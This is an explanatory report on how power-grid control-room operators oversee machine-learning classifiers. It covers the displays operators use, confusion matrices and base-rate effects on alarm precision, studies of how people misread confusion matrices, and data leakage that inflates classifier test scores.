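# Human Oversight of Machine-Learning Classifiers in Control Rooms: What Monitoring Screens Show and How Operators Use Them

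## What does a control-room operator do, and where does a classifier fit in?

An electricity transmission grid carries power at high voltage from generators to towns and factories, and a small team of operators runs it day and night from a control room. The operators watch the grid on screens, speak to power stations and repair crews by telephone, and step in when a line fails or a voltage drifts outside its limits. Computers have helped them since the 1960s. Machine learning now also offers classifiers, which are programs that take in measurements from the grid and label them, for example as "normal", "fault" or "attack". Every classifier gets some cases wrong, and a company that installs one generally relies on the operator to notice. Whether the operator can do so depends on what the screen shows about the classifier and how much attention the rest of the job leaves free.

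### A shift at the transmission desk

In the United States, three to five operators typically share a shift of about twelve hours, rotating between days and nights. *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* (Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon, 2021) describes their mission as keeping the power on, keeping people from getting hurt and protecting the equipment. Few American operators trained as engineers. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) reports that they tend to come from line and substation crews or from the power plants of naval vessels, and that they distrust new software until it has proved consistent. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators at the French grid company RTE as highly trained engineers whose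 job involves studies and planning. Because their backgrounds and duties differ, a statistical chart that suits one group may not suit the other.

Both groups see the grid only through readings from instruments in substations, which measure voltages, power flows and switch positions. A system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) brings the readings to the control room and carries commands back. Even a small or mid-sized company collects thousands of readings every few seconds. The energy management system, a suite of programs that runs on top of SCADA, turns them into information operators can use. Two of the most important programs, state estimation and contingency analysis, arrived in the 1970s, when control centres first had enough computing power to run them, according to Bose, Podmore and Spanel.

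Readings are incomplete, slightly wrong and sometimes contradictory, so a state estimation program looks for the set of voltages and flows that best fits all of them, given how the network connects. Contingency analysis starts from that estimate and computes what would happen if the grid lost a piece of equipment. It removes one line, transformer or generator at a time in the model, recalculates the flows and records any overload or bad voltage. A single run for a large region can cover more than 9,000 such losses. North American standards require a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, but Anderson and colleagues report that companies usually run one every five, which leaves time to fix a run that fails.

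Operators check this output against what they know. Anderson and colleagues give an example from a simulated grid with three parallel lines, where one is out of service and the other two are each loaded to about 70% of their limit. An operator can work out in seconds, using only their own knowledge of the grid, that losing another line would load the last one to about 140% of its limit, a 40% overload. The contingency program calculates an overload of 34.8%, which is close enough for the two figures to support each other.

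How long an operator has to respond depends on what has gone wrong. When the grid exceeds a limit whose breach could start a chain of failures across a whole region, operators must bring it back within that limit in 15 minutes, cutting off customers if necessary. For the wider group of severe results, Anderson and colleagues give a range of 15 to 30 minutes. In that time, the operator has to find the cause, think of a remedy, test it against the present state of the grid and other possible losses, and get approval from the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the region. Operators first try remedies that cost nothing, such as switching a capacitor or a line. Next they order a power station to change its output, which costs money, and they disconnect customers only as a last resort.

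While operators work, the software raises an alarm whenever a reading crosses a limit or a breaker opens, and a single event can set off a long run of alarms. Kroposki (2025) points out in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that ordinary weather alone can cause a great many. Andersen and colleagues also describe false alarms, which report an event that never happened, and nuisance alarms, some of which continue after the operator has dealt with the cause. Operators handle telephone calls amid these alarms, because most control actions still involve a spoken exchange with field crews or neighbouring control centres, in which the receiver repeats the instruction and the sender confirms it.

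NERC's *Situational Awareness for the System Operator* (2017), a voluntary guideline from the body that sets North American reliability standards, lists what a transmission operator should keep track of: flows, voltages, the health of the alarm and contingency software, trouble in neighbouring areas, planned outages, and the weather. It also adopts a standard three-level account of situation awareness, in which an operator perceives the relevant facts, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. An operator who sees a full alarm list but has no idea what caused it has, roughly, reached the first level but not the second.

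Grid companies have met new demands mostly by giving operators more applications and screens. Marot and colleagues describe this history and argue that people cannot go on supervising everything across dozens of displays. In a white paper quoted by the American Public Power Association, NERC concludes that the job demands ever more attention, vigilance and abstract reasoning, and that this leads many in the industry to consider AI.

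### Supervisory control and the four stages of automation

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare it to managing staff, where the supervisor gives general directions and the subordinates work out the details and report back in summary. In their strict definition, the computer runs a control loop by itself, reading sensors and moving equipment, while a person sets its targets and occasionally adjusts them. Grids have a little of this, such as the automatic control that adjusts power station output to match demand. In their broad definition, the computer may only process data for the person or turn the person's commands into detailed actions. Contingency analysis and a classifier that displays a label on a screen both fit the broad definition.

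Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. In a piece for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan gave a slightly longer list, with diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis is the part of the job that a classifier of grid states would share.

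Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four kinds of function that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. On a power grid, SCADA acquires readings, state estimation and contingency analysis process them, the operator makes most of the decisions, and a remote command or a field crew opens the switch. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system may automate one function heavily and another hardly at all.

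A classifier belongs to the analysis stage. It takes readings that other equipment has gathered, labels what they indicate, and leaves the response to the operator. But the label can largely determine the response, because control rooms rely heavily on written procedures. If the procedure for "attack" were to cut a substation's data links, an operator who accepted the label would have little left to decide. If a company wired the label directly to a breaker, it would automate all four functions, and nobody would review the individual decision.

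### How a classifier arrives at a label

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, describes the usual method, supervised learning, as using labelled examples to learn a mapping from inputs to outputs. Suppose a company wants to sort events into "normal", "fault" and "attack". Its developers choose the inputs, for instance voltage, current and frequency at a dozen substations over the past second. They collect cases whose class is already known, from records or, where real events are rare, from simulation. Most of these cases become the training data. During training, the computer adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs match the known classes as closely as possible. The developers keep the rest of the cases as test data, run the trained model on them and count the errors.

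In use, the classifier turns each new set of inputs into a score for every class. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and usually add up to 1, for example 0.15 for normal, 0.62 for fault and 0.23 for attack. The simplest rule picks the highest score, so the screen shows "fault". A company that fears attacks most might instead set a threshold and raise an attack alarm whenever the attack score passes 0.20, as it does here. Lowering the threshold catches more real attacks but causes more false alarms, and somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each attack caught. An operator who sees only the final label cannot tell what threshold that person chose.

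A classifier of this kind can assign only the classes its developers defined. If a voltage sensor starts to fail and there is no class for failing sensors, the classifier still labels the event as normal, fault or attack.

The operator also loses the quick check that works on contingency analysis, where anyone who knows the lines can add 70 and 70. A large neural network reaches its scores through a long series of calculations that match nothing on the grid diagram, and ERCOT names this opacity as a reason why power engineers hesitate to trust such models. Simpler models are easier to follow. A decision tree, for example, is a chain of if-then questions about the readings. A person can trace the path from the measurement to the label, but this takes time that an operator may not have during an incident.

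### Three uses on the grid, and how far each has come

One use of a classifier is to judge whether the grid is secure, meaning that it would survive a sudden loss of equipment. Ordinary contingency analysis compares the grid before the loss with the grid after it has settled, and assumes a smooth transition between the two. It can therefore miss cases where losing a large generator sets off swings that trip further equipment. Simulating those swings takes detailed models and often a lot of computing, so control rooms do it much less. To train a classifier for this task, developers run the slow simulations in advance, label each result secure or insecure, and train the model to predict the label from the present state of the grid.

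In December 2024, CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, published *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. It includes this kind of security assessment among five use cases that a working group chose for their maturity and the industry's interest. However, a 2024 review of machine learning for contingency analysis by Anderson and colleagues found proposals going back to the 1970s but few tools, if any, in utility control rooms. They attribute this to changes in the grid's layout. Each line taken out for maintenance alters the network, and a model trained on the old layout may be wrong about the new one.

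A second use is to identify a disturbance from fast measurements. SCADA readings arrive every few seconds, too slowly to record the shape of an event. Phasor measurement units take precisely timed readings, called synchrophasors, many times a second, fast enough that a short circuit, the loss of a generator and a growing oscillation leave different traces. A classifier can learn to distinguish these traces and label the event while the alarms are still coming in. In related work from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body that works for utilities, Tuohy's *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* presents a neural network, trained on simulated disturbances, that uses synchrophasor data to predict indices of voltage, frequency and angle stability. Each index is a number on a scale, so somebody would have to choose a cut-off to turn it into a "secure" or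 "insecure" label.

The hardest of the three is telling a fault from a cyber-attack. An intruder who sends a false command to a breaker can open it just as a short circuit would, and one who falsifies readings can make a healthy line look broken. After a fault, the next step may be to send a repair crew, but after an attack the operator has to call the security team and doubt the other readings as well. This use is still being researched. Slides from NREL, the US laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, list it among possible next uses of AI with a digital twin, a running simulation of the grid. The AI would find out why something is abnormal and whether an attack is the cause.

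Few of the machine-learning applications that companies and laboratories reported in 2025 and 2026 classify the state of the grid. ERCOT lists two current applications, a forecasting tool and a detector of unusual market prices, and neither labels the grid's state. EPRI (2026) put planning studies, an engineering assistant and the scheduling of power stations on the agenda of an April webcast. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026), from the software vendor OATI, describes three deployments moving from pilot to production, all built on generative or agentic AI, the technology behind chatbots and programs that carry out tasks on their own. Some tools are closer to the operator's work. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm dashboard with an AI model that runs on the control centre's own computers, and operators have tried decision-support tools such as GridOptions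 and Swissgrid's. Classifiers that show the operator a label such as "secure", "fault" or "attack" are still mainly research products, so there is time to think about the design of the screen before they reach many control rooms.

### Three panels made for model builders

Researchers who build such a classifier often present it on a dashboard with three panels. The class-distribution panel is a bar or pie chart of the share of cases in each class. It may describe the training data or the classifier's recent predictions, and the two can look identical on screen. The confusion matrix is a table of test results, with the true classes along one side and the predicted classes along the other. Each cell gives the number of cases with that combination, such as faults mistaken for attacks. The live-prediction panel shows the latest label, usually with its score and the time.

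All three come from model development. Before training, a developer checks the class distribution to see whether a rare class has enough examples for the model to learn from. After testing, the confusion matrix shows which classes the model mixes up, so the developer knows what to fix. A stream of live predictions confirms that the installed software is running and producing sensible output. If there is a problem, the developer has time to stop and retrain the model.

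An operator can do none of that during a shift, and would bring different questions to the same panels. They would want the class distribution to show whether today's grid resembles the one in the training data, or whether the mix of labels has shifted since the morning. They would want the confusion matrix to show how far to trust an "attack" label that has just appeared, and how many attacks the classifier misses. The most practical questions concern the live prediction: which substation it refers to, whether it is urgent, and what else on the desk would confirm it or rule it out. The panels usually have no place for that last item, although it is the one that would let operators use what they already know to catch an error.

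According to Anderson and colleagues, engineers reason abstractly and decide from precise numerical results, while operators decide from past experience, written procedures and conversation with other people. A table of test counts is therefore better suited to engineers.

### Fourteen switches in two and a half minutes

Any new panel also has to fit among the screens and software that operators already use. *Human-Centred Information Visualisation for Improved Situational Awareness & Critical Decision Making* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026), a Monash University study, examines the control rooms of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the power system of the country's eastern and southern states. Each operator sits before seven screens, with a telephone, a small extra display for logged events and sometimes a laptop. The training scenarios involved 28 applications,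 and operators used ten to twelve of them heavily.

The researchers put eye-tracking glasses on an operator with about two years' experience and a specialist with five during a day of mandatory training. The two worked together through three simulated situations of roughly an hour each: a normal day, a shortage of reserve capacity, and a set of unexpected network events. The researchers then matched the gaze recordings to photographs of the screens, which needed so much correction by hand that they mapped only three of the six recordings in full. With AEMO's advice, they chose short periods around important alarms for close analysis.

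One of those periods, from the normal-day scenario, began with an alarm for a line trip, meaning that a line had disconnected. The specialist took two and a half minutes to investigate, using four applications spread over ten windows and switching between them fourteen times, or about once every eleven seconds. The researchers also audited 49 interfaces from the main applications and counted at least fifteen contrasting colours for marking data and five background colours. A person switching windows has to remember a number from one window and work out what the colours mean in the next.

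The less experienced operator handled the same alarm with several small alarm windows open, whereas the specialist had one that filled half a screen. The less experienced operator also made little use of a market summary that the specialist relied on a good deal. Goodwin and colleagues think that both personal habit and the division of tasks between the two may explain these differences. The specialist's own pace also varied between tasks. In a longer task of six and a half minutes, which combined an alarm with work on the grid's operating constraints, the specialist made twelve switches, about one every half-minute.

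The figure of fourteen describes one person on one day, during a period the researchers chose because something was happening, so it is not an average for AEMO or for control rooms in general. The training room also differed from the live one. Participants could make changes on only one of the seven screens, so they often dragged windows to it, and the researchers had turned off the shared wall display. Observation and interviews in the live control room suggest that operators favour the same screen there, which would lessen the distortion. Goodwin and colleagues call for more participants before drawing conclusions about the best layout.

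The more serious limitation for the question of adding a screen is that the study included no classifier and did not compare desks with and without an extra panel. The researchers also did not measure whether switching between windows caused mistakes or delay. Two people are enough to show that the crowding exists. In a scenario meant to represent a normal day, an experienced member of staff already switched windows about every eleven seconds, and a new panel would have to take time from something else. If the specialist had looked at a classifier panel twice, for an average length of time, those looks would have taken about 21 seconds, a seventh of the whole investigation. That figure is only an illustration, but it lends some support to the warning from Andersen and colleagues that one more display may do more harm than good.

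A classifier could also reduce the operator's work. At a workshop in August 2025, AEMO's operators, trainers and managers expressed interest in AI help with filtering alarms, provided that people kept oversight of it, and the Monash team then wrote guidelines for control-room displays. A correct label beside the alarm, in a window the operator has to open anyway, might save several of those fourteen switches, but the same label on an eighth screen, surrounded by a pie chart and a table of test results, would probably add some. Researchers would have to watch the same operators handle the same alarms with and without the panel to find out which effect is larger, and for whom.

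## What does a confusion matrix say about the next alarm, and do people read it correctly?

When a classifier raises an alarm, the operator wants to know whether it is real. A confusion matrix counts how often the classifier was right and wrong on test cases that developers put together. Real disturbances are often far more common among those cases than on a working grid. To judge the alarm, the operator has to correct for that difference using the rate of real disturbances on the grid, which the matrix does not contain.

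### Four cells and what to divide by

Suppose a classifier splits the day into 10,000 windows of just under nine seconds. It labels each one "disturbance" or "normal" and raises an alarm for every "disturbance". Ten windows a day contain a real disturbance. The classifier flags 95% of these, and it also flags 1% of the normal windows. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier. Ten days of operation give these counts:

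| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real disturbance | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The 95 disturbances that set off an alarm are true positives, and the 5 that did not are false negatives, or misses. The 999 normal windows that set off an alarm are false positives, or false alarms. The other 98,901 normal windows are true negatives. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the classifier's prediction, while "true" and "false" refer to whether the prediction was right.

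Four common measures come from these cells:

- Detection rate (recall): true positives divided by all real disturbances, 95 / 100 = 95%.
- False-alarm rate: false positives divided by all normal windows, 999 / 99,900 = 1%.
- Precision: true positives divided by all alarms, 95 / 1,094 = 8.7%.
- Accuracy: correct labels divided by all windows, 98,996 / 100,000 = 99.0%.

Accuracy is nearly useless here because a program that never raised an alarm would miss every disturbance and still label 99.9% of windows correctly, a higher share than the classifier gets right.

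An operator facing an alarm wants to know the classifier's precision, the share of such alarms that turn out to be real. The detection rate has the same numerator, 95, but divides it by the number of disturbances, so it measures how often the classifier raises an alarm when a disturbance occurs. Someone who concludes from "95% detection" that an alarm is 95% likely to be real has divided by the wrong total. On these figures, a twelve-hour shift would produce about 55 alarms, about five of them real, with a false alarm roughly every fourteen minutes.

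### The same classifier at 9% and at 99%

Developers often test classifiers for rare events on equal numbers of each class, because a random sample would contain hardly any disturbances. Suppose they test this one on 1,000 disturbances and 1,000 normal windows. It catches 950 of the disturbances and raises 10 false alarms, so 99% of its 960 alarms are real.

Nothing about the classifier has changed. The detection rate is still 95% and the false-alarm rate is still 1%. But in the test half the windows contained a disturbance, and in operation one in a thousand does. This share is the base rate, and precision moves with it:

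| Real disturbances per 10,000 windows | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general relation:

P(disturbance given alarm) = P(alarm given disturbance) × P(disturbance) / P(alarm)

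The numerator is the detection rate times the base rate, 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095. The denominator is the probability of any alarm, true or false, which is 0.00095 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01094. Their ratio is 0.087, the same 8.7% as in the table of counts.

The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a disturbance in any given window are 1 to 999. The alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 95, so they become 95 to 999, or about 1 to 10.5. A disturbance is still unlikely at those odds, so the alarm is a good reason to look at the substation but a poor one to disconnect anything.

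Better detection would hardly improve these odds. If the classifier caught all ten disturbances a day, precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 49%. A stricter threshold can achieve some of this gain, but the classifier would miss more disturbances. If the threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and detection to 80%, about 44% of alarms would be real, and the classifier would miss two disturbances a day instead of one every two days.

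A false-alarm rate that low is also hard to establish in a test. A classifier with a true rate of 1% has about one chance in twenty of raising no false alarms in 300 independent normal windows. A classifier whose confusion matrix shows zero false alarms may therefore still raise a hundred a day in use.

For cyber-attacks, the base rate is lower and harder to know. If only one window a year contained an attack, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 36,500 false alarms for that one attack. A company that has never confirmed an attack on its grid cannot calculate a base rate from its own records, so any precision figure it shows for an "attack" label depends on a guessed base rate.

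Recent research on grid attacks uses false-alarm rates that look modest but would produce many false alarms over a day. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) sets its detector to flag 5% of harmless windows on a standard small test grid. At that rate, the invented control room would get about 500 false alarms a day. Even if the detector caught every disturbance, only 2% of its alarms would be real.

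The same experiment shows how an alarm can carry no information about one type of attack. The version of the detector that combined network data with physical readings caught essentially every attack with crudely falsified values, but only 6% of "stealthy" attacks, where the intruder alters readings so that they still fit the physics of the grid. It also flagged about 6% of harmless windows. Since a stealthy attack was no more likely to set off the alarm than a harmless window was, hearing the alarm would not change the odds of such an attack.

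The meaning of a false-positive rate also depends on what was counted. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) tests a detector for attacks on the automatic control that adjusts power station output, and describes its false-positive rate of 2.40% as "exceptionally low". The rate comes from 3 false alarms in 125 simulated combinations of sudden load changes, so an operator can't multiply it by the number of time windows in a day to get a daily total. To judge whether 2.40% is low, an operator would have to know how often load jumps of that size occur. The false alarms also came after about 31 seconds, compared with 2.0 to 2.4 seconds for real attacks. An operator could use that delay as a clue, but a confusion matrix doesn't show it.

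Only about 9% of the alarms are real, but operators can often judge an individual alarm better by checking other evidence. Suppose they check each alarm against a separate measurement that confirms 95% of real disturbances and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. Of the 1,094 alarms in ten days, the check would confirm about 90 of the 95 real ones and 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 90% of the confirmed alarms would be real. This works only if the check and the classifier fail for different reasons. If a broken sensor caused a false alarm, a second display fed by the same sensor would confirm it.

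### Rows, columns and the bright diagonal

A confusion matrix for three classes has nine cells, six of which count errors. One public dataset of grid attacks has 37 detailed scenario labels, and a classifier that used them all would have 1,332 possible kinds of error. Dashboards often replace the counts with percentages or shades of colour to keep such tables readable.

When the rows of a confusion matrix are the true classes, dividing each cell by its row total gives the detection rate for each class along the diagonal, where the correct predictions lie. Dividing by the column total gives precision there instead. *NEO* (Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a confusion-matrix tool built at Apple, describes both versions and notes that Bayes' rule connects them. On screen, the two can look identical apart from a caption. Only the column version gives the share of alarms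 that are correct, and that share depends on the test set's base rate. The row version is safer to use in the control room, as long as the live data resemble the test data, but it does not show how likely an alarm is to be correct.

Colour can also make a confusion matrix harder to read. Görtler and colleagues surveyed 20 machine-learning practitioners at Apple, who commonly check a model by looking for a strong diagonal. Correct predictions can outnumber errors by orders of magnitude, so they take up most of the colour scale and the errors become hard to see. Improving the model makes this worse, because it moves more cases onto the diagonal. The Apple tool can remove the diagonal and use the whole colour range for the errors. Eleven of the 20 practitioners also wanted measures such as precision and recall displayed next to the matrix, so that they did not have to work them out from the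 cells each time.

### A score of 0.917 and a fifth of disturbances mislabelled

F1 is a common score that reduces the table to a single number. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) reports it for its grid-attack detector, along with the detection and false-alarm rates. F1 equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the misses and the false alarms. It is high only when recall and precision are both high, and it depends on the base rate because precision does. The invented classifier's F1 is 0.97 on the balanced test and 0.16 in operation.

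When there are several classes, developers often calculate F1 for each class and take the unweighted average, called macro-F1. Every class counts equally, however rare, which keeps a large class from dominating the score. But macro-F1 does not account for some mistakes being worse than others. It does not show whether the classifier mostly mistakes faults for attacks or attacks for faults, although only the second mistake leaves an intruder free to carry on.

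*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) mainly compares simulated quantum models with ordinary ones, but an appendix breaks down the ordinary models' errors on a three-class task. The data come from a laboratory test grid with two generators and four protective relays, and the classes are "no event", "natural" (a disturbance without an attacker) and "attack". The best model, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, reached a macro-F1 of 0.917. It labelled 19.7% of natural disturbances as attacks and 3.5% of attacks as natural.

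| Model | Macro-F1 | Natural disturbances called attacks | Attacks called natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.917 | 19.7% | 3.5% |
| XGBoost | 0.910 | 19.9% | 4.5% |
| Random forest | 0.887 | 30.2% | 2.7% |
| Support vector machine | 0.678 | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.496 | 25.3% | 37.6% |

The support vector machine scores far below LightGBM, yet it mistakes attacks for natural disturbances about as often. The random forest makes that mistake less often than either, but it also labels three in ten natural disturbances as attacks. A company most worried about missing an attack might prefer the random forest, while one with a small security team might not want to handle the false alarms. If either company chose by macro-F1 alone, it would pick LightGBM.

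LightGBM's per-class F1 scores give a better hint of the problem. They were 0.963 for "no event", 0.948 for "attack" and 0.840 for "natural". Islam and Shihavuddin think natural disturbances are the hardest class because injection attacks are designed to resemble them.

The mix of classes in the test data makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in service. Attacks made up 71% of the cases and natural disturbances 23.4%. In 1,000 test cases, LightGBM would correctly label up to 685 attacks and would mislabel about 46 natural disturbances as attacks, or one false alarm for every fifteen correct "attack" labels. If a working grid had a hundred natural disturbances for each attack, then at the same error rates about 20 of the hundred would be labeled attacks, and at most one "attack" label in twenty would be right.

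Even those error rates are probably too low. The three-class results come from a random split of individual rows, which put near-copies of many test cases into the training data. When Islam and Shihavuddin instead assigned whole recording files to either training or testing on a simpler two-class task, LightGBM's macro-F1 fell from 0.905 to 0.594, and it labelled most natural events as attacks. They did not repeat that check with three classes. *Stop Early, Stay Simple* (2026), which divides the same dataset into five classes and also holds out whole files, found no model that scored above 0.45. The 19.7% and 3.5% figures show what a summary score can hide, but operators should not expect a live classifier to do as well.

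*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, shows a starker version of the same problem. It tests whether a classifier can tell if an alarm from a networked patient monitor was caused by an attack, an equipment fault or a genuine change in the patient. The classifier's F1 score for attacks was 0.967, but it recognised only 2 of the 92 windows with a genuine medical event, labelling 71 as attacks and 19 as faults. It labelled both examples of asystole, in which the heart stops beating, as faults. The plain average of the three F1 scores would be about 0.56, which would alert readers to the problem, but a report that gave only the attack score would make the classifier look excellent.

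### What 483 online workers made of the table

People also have trouble reading the matrix. The most detailed evidence comes from *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020). The study began with seven interviews and an online survey of 102 people, using a two-class matrix for an algorithm that predicts whether criminal defendants will offend again.

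All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey respondents struggled with the terms. One asked whether "true positive" meant "positive positive". Just over half of the respondents could not tell which way to read the table, for instance whether a cell showed re-offenders whom the algorithm had labelled low risk or the other way round. Another common mistake, which 45% reported, was to take a whole group for one of its parts, such as reading "positive" as "true positive". In a control room, an operator who made this mistake would count all alarms as real.

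Shen and colleagues then ran an experiment with 483 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. None had come across a confusion matrix before. Each person saw one of five displays and answered the same eleven questions. The group shown the standard matrix got 6.65 right on average. A second group saw the same table with the technical terms replaced by words from the task, such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended", and got 8.18 right. The other three groups saw the plain wording in a tree diagram, a bar chart or a flow chart. Only the flow chart, which had arrows from one category to the next, improved the overall score significantly, by a further 0.73.

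Changing the words takes a developer almost no effort, so a gain of one and a half questions is worthwhile. But scores improved least on the questions that matter most to an operator. Four of the eleven questions asked people to compare groups or work out percentages. One of these asked what share of the defendants labelled high risk did not re-offend, which is equivalent to the share of alarms that are false. Across the four questions, the plain wording raised the average score only from 2.63 to 2.86, a difference that could easily be chance. The flow chart added another 0.30, which was statistically significant. The published averages do not separate the percentage questions from the comparisons, so it is unclear how many people can find precision in a matrix when asked.

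Three further questions asked people to predict the result for a new defendant. Each described someone known not to re-offend and asked how likely they were to be labelled high-risk, which is the false-alarm rate. An operator instead sees the label and must judge whether it is correct. None of the eleven questions asked people to apply the table to a population with a different base rate, which is the step that accounts for the difference between 99% and 9%. So even the best scores in this experiment do not show that people could use a matrix to judge an alarm.

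People with the standard matrix took an average of 489 seconds to answer the eleven questions, or about 44 seconds each, and none of the other displays changed that time by a statistically significant amount. An operator switching windows as fast as the Australian specialist did is unlikely to spend that long on a table of test results, so any useful number in it has to be calculated beforehand.

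### Experts swap the rows and columns too

Grid operators may not do better than a sample of online workers, even though their technical training makes that a reasonable expectation. *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, by Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, gives some reason for caution. The researchers interviewed 18 people as they worked through fifteen tasks. Six used machine learning in their work, six used mathematics but not machine learning, and six used neither. Each person had one of three displays: a table of errors, which became a full confusion matrix for the tasks with several classes; the ROC curve, a standard chart that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes; or Classee, a bar chart the researchers had designed.

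Five of the six people with the table confused false positives with false negatives because they lost track of whether the rows or the columns held the true classes. The display had large labels for both, and people could reopen the tutorial at any time, but the row and column for each class had the same heading. Some people, including two machine-learning practitioners, read the matrix only by row or only by column, so they missed either the false positives or the false negatives for a class.

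People without a technical background were also overconfident with the table, whereas those who used the other two displays were less sure of themselves when they were wrong. This overconfidence may matter more for oversight than the number of mistakes, because an operator who knows they do not understand a chart can ignore it or ask someone, but one who has swapped the rows and columns without noticing will act on the wrong figure.

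Participants did better with the bar chart, which stacks the cases that truly belong to a class in one bar and uses colour and position to separate true classes from predicted ones. In the tasks with several classes, everyone struggled at first to work out what the errors would mean in practice, but wrong answers then became rare with the bar chart and stayed common with the other two. ROC curves show rates without class sizes, so one participant got only as far as "assuming class proportions are equal", which they are not on a grid.

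Only two people from each of the three groups saw each of the three displays, and the researchers say that their quantitative results do not generalise. They had also designed the display that had the best results. The study is good evidence that intelligent people, including some specialists, can misread a labelled matrix, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

A small test by Doknic, Möller and Kralj (2025), in *MLMC*, has similar limits. Six master's students and doctoral candidates answered five questions about sound classifiers twice, once from a spreadsheet with a confusion matrix and once with the researchers' own interactive tool. They gave 19 correct answers out of 30 with the matrix and 29 with the tool. They took 23 minutes on average with the matrix and less than three with the tool. But a recording could carry several labels at once, so the researchers had to make every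 combination that occurred a separate class. The resulting matrix had 80 rows and 80 columns, far larger than a grid classifier with three classes would need.

Doknic and colleagues also discuss Squares, an earlier interactive alternative to the matrix that shows each class's results in coloured boxes, bars and histograms. They consider it impractical when there are many classes. A grid classifier with only three classes, "normal", "fault" and "attack", would not have that problem, so such a display could suit it better than it suited their sounds.

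None of the three experiments recruited control-room operators, who might do better or worse than the participants did. Operators know their grid and read tables all day, and wording such as "alarm, but no fault on the line" would mean more to them than "labeled high risk" means to an online worker. But the participants had a single chart, a clear question and nothing else to do.

### "Nine in a hundred"

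Psychologists have studied a closely related problem for decades, usually by asking people how likely a patient with a positive test result is to be ill, given how often the disease occurs and how often the test errs. Many people find this hard when the facts are given as percentages. It is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases in a single imagined group. For the invented classifier, the percentage version is "0.1% of windows contain a disturbance, the classifier detects 95% of them, and it flags 1% of the rest." The natural-frequency version is "Of 100,000 windows, 100 contain a disturbance, and 95 of those set off an alarm. So do 999 normal windows." The reader only has to compare 95 with 999, because the counts already include the base rate.

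Hoffrage, Krauss, Martignon and Gigerenzer reported in 2015 that natural frequencies improve this kind of reasoning in both simple and complex problems. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues draw on their work to explain why the ROC users had trouble. People get the denominator of a fraction wrong more often than the numerator, and wording that names the denominator helps. For example, "Of every 100 disturbances, the classifier catches 95" names the denominator, which "true positive rate" leaves out.

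People misread confusion matrices even though they consist of counts, so showing counts is not enough. An operator who correctly read that 950 of the 960 alarms in the balanced test were real would still be badly misled about the next alarm. The counts have to come from conditions that resemble the operator's own day, as in "Of the last 1,094 alarms, 95 were real." The company therefore needs to record how its past alarms turned out and keep that record up to date as the grid and the classifier change.

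## Why can a tested classifier fail on the live grid, and would a class-distribution chart show it?

A confusion matrix helps an operator only if the classifier makes mistakes on the live grid about as often as it did in the test. It may make many more, either because the test was too easy, with cases that closely copied the training data, or because the grid has changed since the test. In both cases, the matrix on the screen stays the same. A chart of the classifier's recent labels changes with the live data, but an operator cannot tell from the chart alone whether there are more disturbances or more mistakes. Some serious failures also hardly change the chart.

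### Near-copies in the test set

A test should measure how well a classifier handles events that were not in its training data. Instruments can take many readings a second, so neighbouring readings from the same event are almost identical. If developers shuffle all the readings and set aside a random fifth for testing, many test readings will have near-copies in the training data. The classifier can then score well by matching test readings to those near-copies. Researchers call this data leakage, and the usual remedy is to test only on whole recordings that supplied no training data.

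The effect was large in the laboratory data on which Islam and Shihavuddin tested LightGBM. The data, known as MSU/ORNL after Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, come in 15 files. When they split the rows at random, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training data, almost always within ten rows in the same file. Testing on whole files kept out of training cut this share to about 5%. As a result, LightGBM's macro-F1 on the two-class task fell from 0.905 to 0.594, when random guessing scores about 0.50. They also trained on the early part of each event and tested on the late part, with every file still in both sets. The score was 0.601, so nearly all of the inflation in the random-split score came from rows close together in time.

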